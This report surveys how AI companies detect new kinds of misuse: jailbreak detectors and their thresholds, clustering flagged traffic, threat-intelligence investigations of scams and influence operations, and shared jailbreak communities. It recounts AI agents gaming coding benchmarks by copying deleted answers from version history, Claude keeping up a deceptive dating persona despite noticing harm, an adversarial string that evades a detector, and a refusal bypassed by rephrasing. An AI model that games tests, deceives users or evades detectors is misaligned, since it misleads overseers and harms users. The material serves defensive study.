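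Live traffic can also trigger more alarms than the threshold suggests. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors that use a model's internal signals to detect jailbreaks. For one detector, MTK, thresholds set to flag 5% of a curated set of harmless prompts flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the model. Thresholds based on real users' prompts came much closer to the target, so a company should set them on recent traffic rather than on a curated training set.

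Detectors miss more attacks at stricter thresholds. When Tehabsim and colleagues allowed false alarms on only 1% of real users' prompts, none of the four detectors caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average across the twelve jailbreak families. Some of them had excellent AUROC scores, but AUROC averages over many thresholds that would cause too many false alarms for a company to use.

### How a minimum cluster size delays discovery

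Sangfor's clustering step is a sensible response to the base-rate problem because a person can judge 30 similar conversations together. If every cluster needs at least 30 members, 10,000 flags can form at most 333 clusters. The drawback is that the team learns nothing until enough cases accumulate.

The table continues the example of 10 misuse conversations a day. It assumes that all detected cases join the same cluster and that flagged conversations stay in the pool until the cluster is large enough.

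| Cases detected per day | Days until the cluster has 30 | Misuse conversations by then | Flagged conversations by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 30 | 30,000 |
| 5 | 6 | 60 | 60,000 |
| 1 | 30 | 300 | 300,000 |

Weak detection therefore delays review as well as missing individual cases. If the score catches one case in ten, the misuse continues for a month before anyone reviews it, or longer if the clustering algorithm splits the cases between two groups.

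It could also be permanent. Ming and colleagues don't say how long flagged conversations remain in the pool. If a company kept them for only a week, a misuse detected once a day would never have more than seven conversations in the pool. One detected five times a day would reach 30 on the sixth day, shortly before the oldest were removed.

Lowering the minimum to 5 would cut the longest delay in the table from 30 days to 5, but it would allow up to 2,000 clusters from each day's flags. Sangfor also has a practical reason to wait for 30 cases, because it needs at least that many examples to generate training data. A company could investigate small clusters first and collect more examples only for those that look harmful.

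### Comparing two groups

A misuse may be too ordinary to stand out from all traffic but still be unusually common in one part of it. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) present a tool they built to find such differences. They tested it on AI agents that cheated in coding benchmarks, so the results are only indirect evidence about people misusing an AI system.

Hodoscope splits each agent's work into individual actions, such as reading a file or running a command. A language model summarizes what each action did and why, leaving out project and file names. The tool then embeds the summaries and places them on a two-dimensional map, where similar actions lie close together.

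For each group, Hodoscope estimates how densely its actions fill every part of the map. It does this by placing a small bell curve on each action and adding the curves together. It then subtracts the average density of the other groups:

Δ_g(*p*) = *f̂*_g(*p*) − (1/(*K* − 1)) Σ_{g′ ≠ g} *f̂*_{g′}(*p*)

Here *f̂*_g(*p*) is the density of group *g* at point *p*, and *K* is the number of groups. A high value marks behavior that is much more common in group *g* than in the other groups. Reviewers can explore these areas on the map or follow a suggested order, which favors actions that are in distinctive areas and far from actions already on the list, so that reviewers don't read dozens of near-identical ones.

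The tool found a previously unknown flaw in Commit0, a benchmark in which agents must rewrite code that the testers removed. The project's version history still contained the original code, and some agents copied it. A cluster of these actions stood out for one model, MiniMax-M2.5. After the benchmark's maintainers removed the history, that model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%.

An AI judge can miss this kind of cheating if it hasn't been given a description of it. Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 a similar case from another benchmark, SWE-bench, in which an agent searched the version history for the answer. Claude called it "a routine investigation step". It recognized the problem only after the researchers described the exploit.

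To measure how much review work the tool saves, the researchers counted how many actions a person would have to read before reaching the first confirmed case of cheating. The table gives averages over repeated runs.

| Benchmark | Share of actions that were cheating | Hodoscope | Hodoscope without group comparison | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 17.3% | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | 1.1% | 4 | 62 | 91 |
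| SWE-bench | 3.3% | 3 | 4 | 29 |

Hodoscope reduced the reading by a factor of 6 to 23. But comparing groups made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench, where the result without the comparison varied widely from run to run. On the other two benchmarks, starting with the densest areas of a single group's map worked almost as well. The test also measured only the group known to contain the cheating. A reviewer who didn't know which of Commit0's 15 models to suspect might have to check the top of several lists.

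### Which groups of users to compare

To use this method on misuse, a company needs two groups that differ in how much misuse they contain but are otherwise similar. New and old accounts are a natural choice, because banned users often have to open new accounts. Suppose all 10 misuse conversations in the earlier example come from accounts less than a week old, and such accounts produce 50,000 of the day's million conversations. The misuse then makes up 0.02% of the new accounts' traffic, 20 times its share of all traffic.

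A reviewer reading the new accounts' conversations in random order would get through about 4,500, on average, before finding the first case. If Hodoscope's 23-fold improvement carried over, that number would be about 200, which one person could read in a day. This estimate is optimistic because the rarest cheating in the tests was more than 50 times as common as the misuse here, and 10 conversations among 50,000 might not form a visible cluster. Someone who bought or stole an old account would also be in the wrong group.

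Comparing traffic before and after a product launch could reveal misuse that the new product makes possible. But legitimate use changes at the same time, so most of the distinctive clusters will come from people trying the product as intended. It might be better to compare new and established accounts that both use the product. Because the launch affects both groups, the remaining differences are more likely to reflect who is using it.

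Cost is probably not the main obstacle. Hodoscope processed 11,855 actions, averaging 11,000 characters each, for about $35. At that rate, processing a million conversations of similar length would cost about $3,000. Cheaper models found the cheating about as quickly.

### Harmless change and deliberate imitation

Any of these methods can mistake a change in ordinary use for misuse. Piet and colleagues point out that harmless requests change as people learn what chatbots can do. A feature launch can cause the same kind of change overnight. If a new spreadsheet feature brings in 20,000 unusual but legitimate conversations a day, they will form many clusters that easily pass the 30-member minimum, while a scam with one detected case a day takes a month to reach it.

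One way to reduce these alarms is to have the detector ignore familiar changes. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) describes a test that monitors a stream of prompts and raises an alarm only when there is strong enough evidence that they don't come from any of several known sources. A switch from one known source to another therefore does not count as a detection. A company might adapt the test by adding beta testers' traffic as a known source before a launch, though the method's stated purpose is to find new sources of jailbreaks.

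Updating the reference data can also make detection worse. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 1,600 reference prompts with examples resembling an attack that MTK had almost entirely missed on one model. Detection of that attack rose from 0.2% to 100%, but average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On another model, the same change worsened detection of both the target attack and the others. A company that adds a new category to its reference data should therefore retest the existing categories.

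Attackers can also try to make their prompts look normal. The attack that MTK missed adds a string of characters to a harmful request. On 850 different requests, adding the string cut MTK's detection rate from 93.5% to 11.2% on one model and from 96.9% to 0.7% on another. The string looks strange to a person, but its effect inside these models made MTK less likely to flag the prompts. The attack was not designed to evade MTK, so someone who could test prompts against the detector would probably evade it more often.

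Ordinary traffic is easiest to imitate when the misuse requires nothing unusual. For the dating-app personas described earlier, comparing the studio's traffic with that of other companion apps might have worked better than scoring single messages, but only if the studio's use differed visibly, for example in the number of personas.

### Harms too rare to form a cluster

Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that a behavior found in only one or a few agent runs may not form a visible cluster. A novelty score can in principle pick out an isolated case, but a minimum cluster size then excludes it. A company worried about a single catastrophic request could have people read the 100 highest-scoring conversations each day, whether or not they cluster. In the example of a million conversations, that is a threshold of 0.01%, so reviewers would catch the request only if it were among the strangest of the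 day.

This could work for a request in an unfamiliar cipher. It would rarely help find a dangerous question that is calmly worded, since thousands of harmless conversations would probably score higher. All of these methods will likely miss misuse that is both rare and ordinary in tone, leaving it undiscovered until someone reports it or an investigator finds it in an account already suspected of something else.

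## Investigating accounts and operators

Threat-intelligence investigators start with a suspicious account rather than scanning all traffic. They can read weeks of the account's activity, compare it with other accounts and look for its output on the open internet. This lets them recognize misuse that looks ordinary in any single message, but only in accounts that someone has had a reason to examine.

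Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page divides the work into six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) lists only detect, investigate, disrupt and expose. Much of the difference is wording, since OpenAI also names suspects and passes its findings to the teams that build its detectors. But Anthropic lists strengthening its safeguards as a separate step, and that step matters most for a new category of misuse, because banning one user leaves the gap open for the next.

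### From a lead to a ban

A lead can come from the company's own detectors, its enforcement staff, partners or public sources. It can also involve activity that classifiers already blocked. In May 2026, a classifier blocked every request for help with a grant application on virus research, but Anthropic investigated because a military institute was to do the work. It found that the requests came from a reseller platform that served dozens of researchers.

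Investigators then read the account's history. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) places a meaningful share of threat activity in a "gray zone" of requests that could be innocent or abusive, such as translating a text or building a website. One group of Korean-language accounts did mostly this kind of work. Each account handled one type of job, such as converting a browser extension, and could have belonged to an ordinary developer. As a group, the accounts overlapped with a security firm's findings about phishing attacks on South Korean diplomatic missions.

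Operators often supply the missing context themselves because they use the same accounts for office work. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes a scam center, probably in Myanmar, that used ChatGPT to allocate desks and dormitory places. Another user gave "scammer" as an occupation when asking for tax advice, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a covert influence operation whose operators asked ChatGPT to polish work reports that revealed their security precautions.

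Investigators can sometimes see both what a scam's target sees and how the scammers produced it. One scam operation texted an OpenAI employee who investigates such schemes. The text led to a WhatsApp group where half a dozen people seemed to be discussing investments. OpenAI could see that the scammers had written every part, because the whole discussion appeared in the operation's ChatGPT account as a single block of Chinese text for translation.

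The next task is to find related accounts through links such as shared infrastructure and repeated prompts. Anthropic connected about 70 supposedly independent news sites to one Claude account because the sites all used the same hosting setup. In another case, one person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts to produce fake political news, using a program that always requested 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image prompts. That fixed format would make any other account using it easy to recognize.

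Investigators can also link accounts by their payment details, so operators disguise those details. Anthropic attributes one pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, who were collecting Claude's answers to train Alibaba's models. The operators used virtual payment cards and disposable email addresses, and routed their connections through home internet addresses.

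However, a shared connection doesn't prove a shared operator. After Anthropic banned that pool, Alibaba's traffic moved to a second one, where some accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, two other Chinese companies that used the same reseller. Stolen access keys create the opposite problem, because the misuse appears under a legitimate customer's name. One hacktivist used stolen keys for a month-long campaign, which mixed the attack traffic with that of the keys' owners.

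Attribution means working out who is behind the accounts, and each part of the answer can have its own level of confidence. In a case involving surveillance of Chinese dissidents, Anthropic had high confidence that two clusters of accounts belonged to the same actor, but only medium confidence that the actor was a contractor with government clients. OpenAI found the same images in two influence operations that it traced to China, but called this "insufficient to conclusively establish a connection". Neither company attached a probability to its terms in these cases, so outsiders can't check whether "high confidence" claims are right as often as they should be.

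A company can ban an account without knowing who owns it, so attribution is more useful for telling whether the next account with the same behavior belongs to the same operator or a different one. A different operator is better evidence of a new category of misuse, because more than one group is then doing it.

OpenAI's case reports usually separate the actor, the actor's behavior, the model's completions (its output) and the impact. Anthropic's reports more often follow the stages of the operation and end with Anthropic's countermeasures. OpenAI's format makes it easier to see what a classifier could have caught, because it separates the model's output from what the operator did with it elsewhere.

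In its weapons cases, Anthropic uses "disrupted" to mean that it banned every account it could link to the actor. These bans can include accounts whose own content is harmless. Of nine accounts linked to a Russian team developing drone software, eight were used only for ordinary freelance work. In at least one case, OpenAI went beyond banning accounts and blocked new registrations by a scam operation in Poipet, Cambodia, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*.

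Banning an account may not end the misuse. A consultant used Claude to help build a surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service, but the finished product runs on local models, so Anthropic could stop only further development. Operators also come back. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a Russian influence operation that the company had exposed a year earlier.

Finally, investigators pass their findings to the people who maintain the safeguards. In one Chinese surveillance case, Claude refused a request but complied after the user rephrased it. Anthropic is using that failure to train models and design new safeguards. Much of the feedback Anthropic describes is narrower, such as detectors for one actor's "behavioral signatures". These detectors help if the same actor returns, but may do little against someone who causes the same harm in a different way.

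### The dating-app network

Much of a case can lie outside the conversations, as it did with the China-based studio described earlier and its 4,700 AI personas. The studio advertised its dating apps as fully human, but users swiped through a feed with about three Claude personas for every real person. The real people were gig workers the studio paid to do what Claude could not, such as make live video calls or follow a match on social media. Users had a limited quota of matches and messages and could buy more with in-app coins.

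Claude handled about 2.36 million messages in the two weeks that Anthropic examined, or roughly 170,000 a day. That averages about 500 messages per persona, and at most 94 for each of the 25,000 or more people talking with the personas.

In its prompt, the studio instructed the personas never to disclose that they were automated and to deflect requests for photos or video calls. These instructions were suspicious but did not prove deception, since a legitimate companion app may also ask a model to stay in character. Users of a legitimate app know they are talking to software, but investigators could not tell from the prompt what the studio's users had been led to believe.

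Claude answered in character in nearly all of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled. In a small number, it identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character, including when users disclosed a serious illness or acute distress. A monitor that read Claude's reasoning might therefore have found a lead that was missing from the messages.

Other evidence pointed to deception, starting with the advertising, which contradicted the three-to-one feed. The studio had also used Claude to build the apps, and its developer documentation described how to hide features from app-store reviewers. Its software invented likes and profile visitors and tracked which users had begun to suspect a bot. An honest companion service would have little reason to do that. The network's traffic also ran through infrastructure that Anthropic could tie to the operator.

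Anthropic doesn't say which of these clues came first. Most of the accounts belonged to proxy networks that resell access from China, and Anthropic often bans such accounts for that reason alone. It may have first noticed the studio because of the access violation and recognized the scam later.

The company banned the studio's accounts, including those held by employees, and alerted the other AI companies whose models the studio had used. The company describes no new classifier for this kind of scam, which is understandable because a useful detector would have to compare what an app shows its users with what it sends to the model, and the traffic usually doesn't include what users see.

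A romance scam can be much easier to detect. In February 2026, OpenAI described a network, very likely based in Cambodia, that lured Indonesian men to a fake dating agency. Its staff pasted material from the scam into ChatGPT and had the model write daily reports estimating how much money to take from each victim in a final "kill". One such report would be enough to reveal the fraud. The two operations did similar harm, but the Cambodian one used the model to keep its records as well as to write flirtatious messages.

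Anthropic considers the dating-app network similar to, but much larger than, a 2025 case in which a Telegram bot wrote dating messages for other scammers, and says the network used no novel technique for misusing a model. The harm was familiar, but a small workforce could now keep thousands of false identities in conversation at once.

### How weapons software became a separate category

Between its threat reports of November 2025 and September 2026, Anthropic began treating software for conventional weapons as a separate category. It published six cases: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In four, the actors worked on weapons or targeting systems. The other two involved buying goods for Russian defense customers and gathering intelligence on a foreign weapon.

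Much of the work resembled civilian engineering. The actors wrote control software, ran simulations and drafted specifications, and they divided the work among sessions to conceal its purpose. Occasionally the purpose showed anyway. The Yemeni group test-fired a guided rocket and returned within hours to ask Claude why the test had failed. A Chinese researcher building software to plan attacks on air defenses changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan midway through the project.

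Governments, United Nations panels and outside investigators traditionally uncovered weapons programs from recovered hardware and public sources. Their findings describe finished weapons and supply routes, so they would give a classifier few examples of what an engineer might ask an AI model. Anthropic's existing safeguards blocked many but not all of the Yemeni group's requests.

Anthropic says it found all four development cases through "internal investigations into suspected weapons development". This suggests that investigators were already searching for such work when they found these accounts. Such a search can show that one odd case belongs to a wider category, though it tends to find operations that resemble the first. Anthropic doesn't say which case came first or what prompted the search.

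The company already had a rule against weapons development, but it needed to know how capable its models were at this work and how to block it.

*Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), published on the same day as the threat report, presents new evaluations. In one, a model wrote software to steer a simulated drone into a vehicle and had 12 launches to improve the software. The table shows the share of launches that hit the vehicle.

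| Model | Parked, brightly colored vehicle | Vehicle moving at road speed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 80% | 47% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 70% | 20% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 53% | 17% |
| Kimi K3 | 15% | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5% | 0% |

None of the models could reliably hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, evasive or surrounded by decoys. Other tests covered dropping a payload, flying without satellite navigation, and locating people from their photos and posts. The last test corresponds to the surveillance cases in the threat report.

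Evaluations like these can help a company decide which models most need protection, but they don't show how common the misuse is. Anthropic also acknowledges that the evaluations don't directly measure how much a model helps a real weapons program, which still needs materials, manufacturing and tests on hardware. The result for Kimi K3 also matters because it is an open-weight model, so people can run it on their own computers, where Anthropic's bans and classifiers have no effect.

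Anthropic expects its new weapons classifiers to make mistakes because the same engineering has civilian uses, but argues that starting with imperfect classifiers and improving them is better than leaving the risk unaddressed. It doesn't report their precision or recall. Six cases would be a very small test set, and Anthropic doesn't say what other examples it used. The Russian purchasing case would be particularly hard to catch because the requests were mundane.

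### What a catalogue of attacker techniques leaves out

Investigators can also compare many cases by describing them in the same terms. In cybersecurity, those terms usually come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do. It lists 14 tactics, which are goals such as avoiding detection, and hundreds of techniques for achieving them.

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) applied this catalogue to the 832 accounts mentioned earlier, which Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse. They extracted the actions described in the summary of each account's activity and matched each action to a technique. This produced 13,873 observations covering all 14 tactics and 482 techniques. The table shows four of the most common uses and one rare one.

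| Use of Claude | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing attack tools, mostly malware | 69% |
| Disguising files or information | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 55.9% |
| Weakening a target's defenses | 54.9% |
| Moving from machine to machine inside a network | 6.5% |

The mapping shows that most of these people used Claude to prepare an attack, and far fewer used it to make decisions inside a victim's network. It also lets Anthropic track changes over time and compare the results with those of other security teams that use the catalogue.

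Guru and colleagues then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. Traditional formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them makes the whole risk zero. Guru and colleagues add their components instead, so someone with clear malicious intent and working malware but no known victim still receives a score that reflects their intent and capability. This suits an early investigation, when some facts are usually missing. The score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

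The 54 accounts that used Claude to move around inside a network had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Part of this gap may come from how the score is calculated, since someone already inside a victim's network is likely to rate higher on impact. The number of techniques correlated only weakly with the risk score (0.27), accounting for about 7% of the variation.

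The operator of an espionage campaign that Anthropic exposed in November 2025 scored 100, the highest of any case, but used only 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. The operator used software that let Claude carry out one stage of an attack after another and choose the next step with little human involvement. ATT&CK has entries for the individual steps but none for an AI agent that links them and decides what to do next. An attack in which a person types every command could therefore have the same list of techniques as one that an AI agent carries out largely on its own.

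Guru and colleagues report that every observation fitted the catalogue, but their method made that result very likely. They chose accounts with enough detail to map and then looked for the kinds of actions the catalogue describes. The study therefore can't show how much misuse falls outside the catalogue. Wu and colleagues had a similar problem when they gave a model a list of known illegal activities and it proposed few new ones.

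The study's main trend is a rise in the share of accounts with at least medium risk, from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues think attackers are using AI for riskier work, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. The selection also makes the trend harder to interpret, because the figures cover only banned accounts that Anthropic could document well, which may differ from attackers in general.

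The espionage campaign would rank alongside dozens of medium-risk accounts if it were judged only by the number of techniques it used. Anthropic has since begun developing signals for autonomous, multistep attacks and is discussing changes to the catalogue with MITRE. A simpler precaution would be for investigators to describe in their own words whatever the catalogue doesn't cover.

### How often the misuse is new

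Between February 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks. It found that the actors had repeatedly added AI to their existing ways of working instead of building new ones around it. In the cyber cases in its October 2025 report, it found no evidence of new tactics. Scammers mostly used ChatGPT to translate, write messages and produce material for social media.

OpenAI had reached a similar conclusion earlier. Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations for the company, told Michigan Public (2024) that these operations were "mixing" human and AI-generated content. The pattern was still visible in October 2026. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a fake research center whose Russian operators used ChatGPT to create false documents. But much of what the center published appeared to be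 original research by local employees who did not know whom they were working for.

Anthropic likewise says that none of the cyber operations in its September 2026 report depended on an entirely novel technique. The operations did take less labor than before, with single operators handling dozens of victims in parallel. An investigator should therefore expect most leads to be known harms that now take less labor or happen at a larger scale. These harms may still require new detectors, as the dating-app case shows, but existing rules will often cover them.

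One exception is an operation OpenAI reported in June 2026, which used invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer to keep criticizing the United States. OpenAI thought this tactic appeared to be new.

None of these reports can show how often misuse is new, because they include only cases that the companies caught and chose to publish. Detection probably favors familiar methods, since investigators know what to look for, but publication can favor new ones. Anthropic, for example, says its cases "aren't typical misuse" and were the most notable and novel it had identified. Nobody outside the companies can tell which bias is stronger.

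Missing cases can also distort reassuring figures. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to commit them. Any scam that OpenAI fails to recognize would be left out of the count of scams, making the ratio look better than it is.

Outsiders can sometimes check the publicly visible parts of a case. In August 2026, OpenAI banned accounts in Russia that had promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community based in Israel. Fortune (2026) contacted one of the authors listed on the institute's website, who had not known it was using her name. Other listed experts had died before the institute was founded. The institute rejected the suggestion that it was not a legitimate think tank. Fortune's findings support OpenAI's claim that the website was deceptive, but they can't confirm what the operators did with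 ChatGPT, because only OpenAI and the operators have seen the activity in those accounts.

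## Reports from customers, researchers, forums and other companies

Investigators need a reason to examine an account, and that reason often comes from outside the company. Customers and victims see what happens after the model answers. Forum members trade jailbreaks that may still be rare in the company's traffic. Researchers and bug bounty hunters attack models and record what worked. Another company may see the phone numbers, payments or fake profiles of an operation that gets its text from a chatbot.

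### What customers notice

Sangfor learns mainly from customers about harms that its guardrail wasn't trained on, as it did when the bank reported gambling requests. Ming and colleagues list more sources for new jailbreaks, including customer feedback, tests by Sangfor's staff, research papers and security forums.

A bank knows what its assistant is for, so it can tell that a question about staking plans is out of place there. On a general chatbot, the same question would not stand out among the thousands of hobbies people ask about. The bank therefore supplied both an example and the judgment that it was unacceptable, while clusters and novelty scores can supply only examples.

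Sangfor's automated retraining saves at most about 74 hours per threat, so if a customer takes an extra week to complain, the delay is longer than the time saved. Ming and colleagues say that the pace of updates now depends on how quickly threats surface and pass release review.

Automated discovery may still work, and a company could test a novelty score by running it on stored traffic from the weeks before a complaint. If a gambling cluster would have reached 30 members before the bank called, the score works and the company should rely on it more. If the cluster would never have formed, customers are catching misuse that the software can't.

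Customer reports also miss a large class of misuse, in which the customer is the one misusing the model. Sangfor sells to businesses, which have good reason to complain about misuse by their own users. A scammer with a personal ChatGPT account has no reason to report the scam. The victim may complain, but probably to a bank, a messaging service or the police, because the victim can't tell from a text message which model wrote it.

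Some reports will be wrong or malicious. Sangfor's staff confirm every new threat before the guardrail learns from it, partly to make the training data harder to poison.

### Jailbreaks shared in online communities

In 2023, people shared jailbreaks openly and often tagged them as such. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) used those tags to build an early collection in *Do Anything Now*. They gathered 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 from 14 sources across Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreaks.

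The people who posted the jailbreaks had already separated them from ordinary role-play prompts, so the tags gave the researchers labels with almost no work. This was especially useful because most of the jailbreaks had embeddings close to those of ordinary role-play prompts, and a company searching its traffic by meaning alone would have had trouble telling the two apart.

Shen and colleagues then measured how similar each pair of jailbreaks was based on how many character changes it took to turn one into the other. They linked similar pairs and used an algorithm to find tightly linked groups. This produced 131 "communities", which are families of prompts rather than groups of people.

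About 91% of the families had fewer than nine prompts. These spread to two sources and circulated for 42 days on average, while the larger families reached seven sources and lasted 208 days. Some families were still circulating when data collection ended, so their true lifetimes were longer.

A jailbreak prompt can keep circulating after it stops working, but some still worked. In the researchers' tests, five prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The oldest of the five had been online for over 240 days, so OpenAI could have collected it months earlier. By November 2023, a new version of ChatGPT resisted most of the prompts tested, though small changes in wording restored much of their success.

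Forums can also give early warning of where a jailbreak will spread. Prompts reached the prompt-sharing websites an average of 23 days after they first appeared on Reddit or Discord, so a company that read the forums would have had time to prepare before a jailbreak reached that wider audience. This advantage shrank after September 2023, when more jailbreak families began to appear on the websites.

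Private groups gave less warning. One family of jailbreak prompts took 109 days to spread from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit, because members had asked each other to keep the prompts off public platforms to avoid detection. Following the most active posters would also not have been enough. Most of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak did so only once, and the 28 that shared them for more than 100 days posted about nine each, less than a fifth of the total.

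A forum post about a jailbreak is stronger evidence that it will soon spread than that it is new, because the poster has probably already tried it on a model. Forums are also more useful for finding new kinds of jailbreak than new kinds of harm, since a popular jailbreak works with many different requests. Sangfor likewise got techniques from forums and harm categories from customers.

In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) studied uncensored models, which lack safeguards against harmful requests and which no AI company monitors. They found 32 listings about such models on three underground forums, mostly for erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking. Experienced members gave newcomers scripts and instructions. A company could use listings like these to learn what people want from a model without safeguards, but 32 are too few to show a trend.

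The same study shows that a platform can miss thousands of uncensored models if it waits for reports. According to Lin and colleagues, Hugging Face, which hosts open models, removes uncensored ones only when users report them. The researchers started from 1,218 known uncensored models and traced which models and datasets had been used to build others. They classified 11,598 of the 17,104 models they examined as uncensored, and a random check of 84 of these found that all were. But many of these models have legitimate uses. The most downloaded, Mistral-7B-v0.1, is a general-purpose model released without moderation, so its 19 million downloads are weak evidence of misuse.

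### Researchers and bug bounties

Researchers can find a weakness before anyone exploits it, and they usually describe it well enough for a company to produce more examples. But their reports help only if the company acts on them. Shen and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI, Zhipu AI, Databricks, LMSYS and FlowGPT. By the time they submitted the paper, only LMSYS had formally acknowledged the report, though FlowGPT's security team was also investigating. The others may have acted without replying, but a researcher who hears nothing has less reason to report the next finding privately.

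A bug bounty pays outsiders for valid reports of a flaw. Anthropic and OpenAI have both offered bounties for jailbreaks. A good submission includes a working attack and the model's answer, and a reviewer has to judge whether it qualifies. A company that had no examples then has a labeled one, and it can use the attack to generate more for a first detector.

Bounties are less useful for finding harms that a company has not thought of. To decide whom to pay, the company has to define what counts as a success, usually a forbidden answer. A bounty for jailbreaks would not have rewarded someone for getting betting advice from Sangfor's guardrail, because no rule prohibited it. A company could offer a separate prize for harmful uses that its policy doesn't cover and have people judge each entry. It would probably receive many weak entries, but any good ones would be hard to get another way.

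Bounty examples also show what kinds of misuse are possible without showing how common they are. Participants try to win the prize, so their prompts may be more elaborate than those of real scammers. A detector tested only on bounty submissions could miss cruder misuse.

### From a scam report to a search

A scam report rarely identifies an AI account. It contains the scam's wording, an invented company name, a web address, a phone number or the name on a bank account. Investigators can search the AI company's traffic for these details, read the matching accounts, and look for related ones.

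The best search terms are specific to the scam. OpenAI's *Operation "Wrong Number"* (2025) describes a scheme that offered people high pay for trivial tasks, then asked them to pay deposits. An OpenAI investigator received one of the scheme's text messages, which ChatGPT had generated. Many of the network's conversations named the same supposed employers, and public reports had already linked two of those names to scams. Searching for a fake employer's name would have returned far fewer innocent conversations than searching for "deposit".

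Part of the evidence may be missing from the AI company's records. The follow-up message that the investigator received on WhatsApp did not appear to come from OpenAI's models. OpenAI thought the scammers used standard text for these early messages and used ChatGPT mainly to translate the conversations that followed. A search for one of the early messages could find nothing even though the scammers were using the model every day.

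A search can also find the scam's targets, who may ask ChatGPT whether a message is genuine. OpenAI estimates that there are up to three such checks for every use by a scammer. If the upper estimate held for one scam's wording, three quarters of the matches could come from targets. Investigators can often tell the two groups apart because the scam message appears in the model's answer to a scammer but in a target's question.

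Those questions could also give early warning. If 50 people ask in one week whether the same job offer is genuine, the company has something close to 50 victim reports without anyone filing a complaint. OpenAI doesn't say whether it uses such questions to find scammers.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a case that began when WhatsApp gave OpenAI a lead about the Poipet scam operation mentioned earlier. OpenAI found accounts that ran investment, romance and gambling scams and impersonated the police. It banned them and passed further signals to other companies and the authorities.

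The tip also led OpenAI to conclude that some of the scam operation's workers may have been victims of trafficking. The accounts contained records of workers' debts, fines and salary deductions, and some conversations referred to apparent detention and escape attempts. A messaging service might have seen only the scammers' messages to their targets, because the operation's internal paperwork was in ChatGPT.

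OpenAI doesn't say what WhatsApp's lead contained, when it arrived or when the bans followed, so the case can't show how quickly such a tip leads to bans. It supports using outside leads to find accounts, but it is weaker evidence that they reveal new categories of misuse, because the scams were of familiar types.

Public warnings can also give any AI company terms to search for, such as the name of a fake law firm. In February 2026, OpenAI described scammers who invented at least six law firms and charged fraud victims for help recovering their money. The FBI and at least one real law firm had issued alerts about the scheme, though OpenAI doesn't say whether the alerts started its investigation.

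### What AI companies share with each other

The main formal arrangement is run by the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit supported by the industry. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) sets out:

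- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks
- threats to models, such as people trying to gain unauthorized access
- dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks

Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use information shared under its agreement only for safety and security. They may use it to improve detectors and to generate synthetic training data that fixes known gaps, so a jailbreak shared by one company could be another company's first training example. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have shared collections of jailbreaks. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop test data and guidance for dual-use questions about biology and cybersecurity.

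The Forum kept the agreement narrow so that the right specialists would receive information they could use, so it doesn't clearly cover many of the new categories in this report. A new jailbreak fits easily, but betting advice or a dating app staffed by AI personas does not, unless the case also involves a jailbreak or unauthorized access. Companies have to share such cases through other contacts, as WhatsApp did with OpenAI. Smaller suppliers such as Sangfor are not members, though the Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier AI companies.

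The Forum says sharing is ongoing but publishes no figures for how long a warning takes to reach other members. Formal incident reports to governments follow a separate process with its own legal deadlines.

### Sharing with governments

Many AI developers also have voluntary channels to the US government, including its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026). Meserole, who directs the Forum, urged Congress to build on existing channels instead of creating new ones.

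New channels followed anyway, mostly for cybersecurity. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) describes a government group in which AI developers and providers of essential services share information about software vulnerabilities. Muncaster's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (2026) reports that an industry alliance announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange in August 2026.

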